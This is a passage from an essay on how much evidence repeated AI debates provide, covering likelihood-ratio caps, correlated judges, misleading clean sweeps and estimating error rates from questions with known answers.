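New debates are probably less correlated than repeated readings of one text, since each can include different arguments. But they share a question, a debating model and a judge, and even a correlation of 0.2 reduces an extremely large figure to about 7.

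### The cap on the likelihood ratio

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that adding jurors who share the same evidence makes a jury's vote more reliable only up to a limit. Jurors can correct one another's mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding jurors won't make the hair less misleading. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

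In self-play debate, the shared elements are the question, its wording, the debating model and the judge. More debates show more exactly which answer this set-up favours, but not whether it favours the right one. For that, the reader has to consider how the same set-up performs on comparable questions:

likelihood ratio of a record = share of right answers that get such a record / share of wrong answers that get such a record

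Every two-answer question has one right answer and one wrong one, so this ratio takes a simple form. If m is the proportion of such records in which the leading answer is wrong, then

cap on the likelihood ratio = (1 − m) / m

| Such records that mislead (m) | Cap | Belief in A if it was 50% before | Belief in A if it was 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| 24% | 3.2 | 76% | 44% |
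| 10% | 9 | 90% | 69% |
| 1% | 99 | 99% | 96% |

Suppose a reader thinks the charge has a 20% chance of shortening journeys, then sees a 72–28 debate record for "yes". If 24% of such records mislead, the reader should still think the charge probably won't shorten journeys. Another thousand debates with the same win rate would not change that.

The cap can differ between the two answers, because a lead is stronger evidence when it goes to the side that the format handicaps. In a format that helps whoever attacks a proposal, "no" might lead on 90% of the questions where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. A lead for "no" would then have a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. "Yes" would lead on 40% of the questions where it is right and 10% of those where it is wrong, so a lead for "yes" would have a ratio of 0.4/0.1 = 4.

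A panel of different models can also provide only limited evidence. In an experiment reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified the relationship between pairs of sentences. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts matched the majority view of 100 people, which is odds of 10 to 1. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 99.99%, or about 10,000 to 1.

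Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the loss with an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small models two different prompts. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was far more accurate, but its correlation was 0.56, so its three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. As more judges join, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1 divided by the correlation. This number describes how much averaging reduces random error, but it doesn't predict how often the majority is right, so a reader can't use it in place of m.

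### When a clean sweep is weaker evidence

A 25–0 record can be weaker evidence than a 19–6 record. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed police line-ups in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty, three unanimous witnesses raise that to about 94%, but ten raise it to only about 59%. Ten witnesses would rarely all pick even a guilty suspect in a fair line-up, so the line-up was probably badly run.

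A clean sweep can be weaker evidence than a closer record if a fault in the set-up could have produced it. Suppose each question is debated 25 times. On 95% of questions, the correct side has a 76% chance of winning each debate. On the other 5%, a fault gives every win to one side, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. Ordinary debates produce a 25–0 record for the correct side on only about 1 in 1,000 questions, so nearly all clean sweeps come from the fault, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the winning side is just 1.04. A 19–6 record is much better evidence because this fault can't produce it.

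An answer can also win every debate because it is better supported, as should happen when a model debates whether a judge may take a bribe. So whether a more lopsided record is stronger evidence depends on what usually causes such records, and researchers need to count misleading records separately for each range of win rates.

### Estimating the cap from known answers

Questions with known answers can supply the proportion of misleading records. Liu shows how much researchers can learn from only two attempts per question. With μ as the average accuracy and ν as the share of questions on which both attempts are right,

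correlation = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ))

Suppose the correct side wins both debates on 68% of questions, one of the two on 16% and neither on 16%. Its average win rate is then 76%, and the correlation between the two debates' outcomes is 0.56. With only two debates per question, Liu's formulas imply that the majority of a very large number of debates could be right on anywhere from 60% to 92% of the questions. For example, the correct side might always win on 60% of questions, always lose on 8%, and win about half the time on the remaining 32%. The majority would then be right on 60% of all questions if the correct side's chance on the close ones were slightly below 50%, and on 92% if it were slightly above.

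So researchers need many debates on each question. Suppose one side wins between 65% and 80% of the debates on each of 200 questions, and that side is right on 150 of them. Then m is 25% and the likelihood ratio is 3. The Wilson interval for the 75% of questions on which the winning side is right runs from 69% to 80%, which puts the ratio between about 2.2 and 4.1.

The results of Khan and colleagues give a rough range for the cap. GPT-4-Turbo's majority verdicts were wrong on 17% of questions, which corresponds to a cap of about 5. The combined human verdicts were wrong on one or two of 47 questions, which corresponds to a cap between about 20 and 50. These figures apply to debates about stories with checked quotes, and they don't separate lopsided records from close ones.

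The test questions have to resemble the open question, including in how much the judge already knows. Even a fairly close match may not be enough. Igoe and colleagues trained a classifier to judge hypotheses in two areas of biology and tested it in a third. It still gave probabilities on about the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Depending on which area it was tested in, it kept 26% to 70% of the improvement in overall score that came from training on all three.

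Applying an error rate from factual questions to a question of value requires a further assumption. Researchers might find that 25% of 72–28 records favor the wrong answer on questions about traffic, then apply that rate to whether shorter journeys justify a higher cost for hospital cleaners. They would be assuming that the judge's priorities mislead it about values as often as its factual errors mislead it about traffic. No answer key exists to test that assumption.

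If "better supported" means that the reasons for an answer survive criticism, researchers could compare the debate results with the conclusions that informed people reach after long discussion. Those conclusions would substitute for an answer key, though people who start with different values may reach different ones. The win rate is easier to defend as evidence on the factual parts of the question, such as whether buses run early enough for the cleaners. Readers could use the debates to revise their view of the facts and weigh the values separately.

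### What a near-even record means

If the set-up treats the two answers alike, a 50–50 record has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a reader who was 90% sure of "yes" should stay about 90% sure rather than drop to 50%. A 50–50 record over 100 debates also doesn't show that the two sides are exactly level, since the interval for the underlying win rate runs from 40% to 60%.

An even record can have explanations other than balanced support. The judge may be unable to tell a good case from a bad one, or the judge's prior may cancel out a difference in support. If support gives the charge an advantage of 0.8 in log-odds and the judge's prior gives free entry the same advantage, each side will win about half the debates. Before reading anything, this judge would have picked the charge only 31% of the time. After correcting for the priors, this even record is stronger evidence for the charge than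 the 75% record from the judge who started at 70%.

Researchers can test whether the judge can tell which side argued better by showing it each transcript twice, reversing the order of the speakers if they wrote simultaneously. If the two verdicts agree on nearly every transcript, something in the arguments is deciding the debates, and each side sometimes argues better. If they agree only about half the time, the judge is close to guessing. Agreement doesn't prove good judgment, because a judge might consistently reward the longer speech. The judge must also pick the correct side on questions of similar difficulty with known answers.

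If the judge passes both tests and has no prior lean, a near-even record is some evidence against a large difference in support. This evidence is stronger the more often clearly better-supported answers win by a wide margin in the same set-up. If they do so on 90% of questions with known answers, a near-even record makes a large difference much less likely. If they do so on only half, the record is weak evidence, because many clearly better-supported answers also end up with near-even records.
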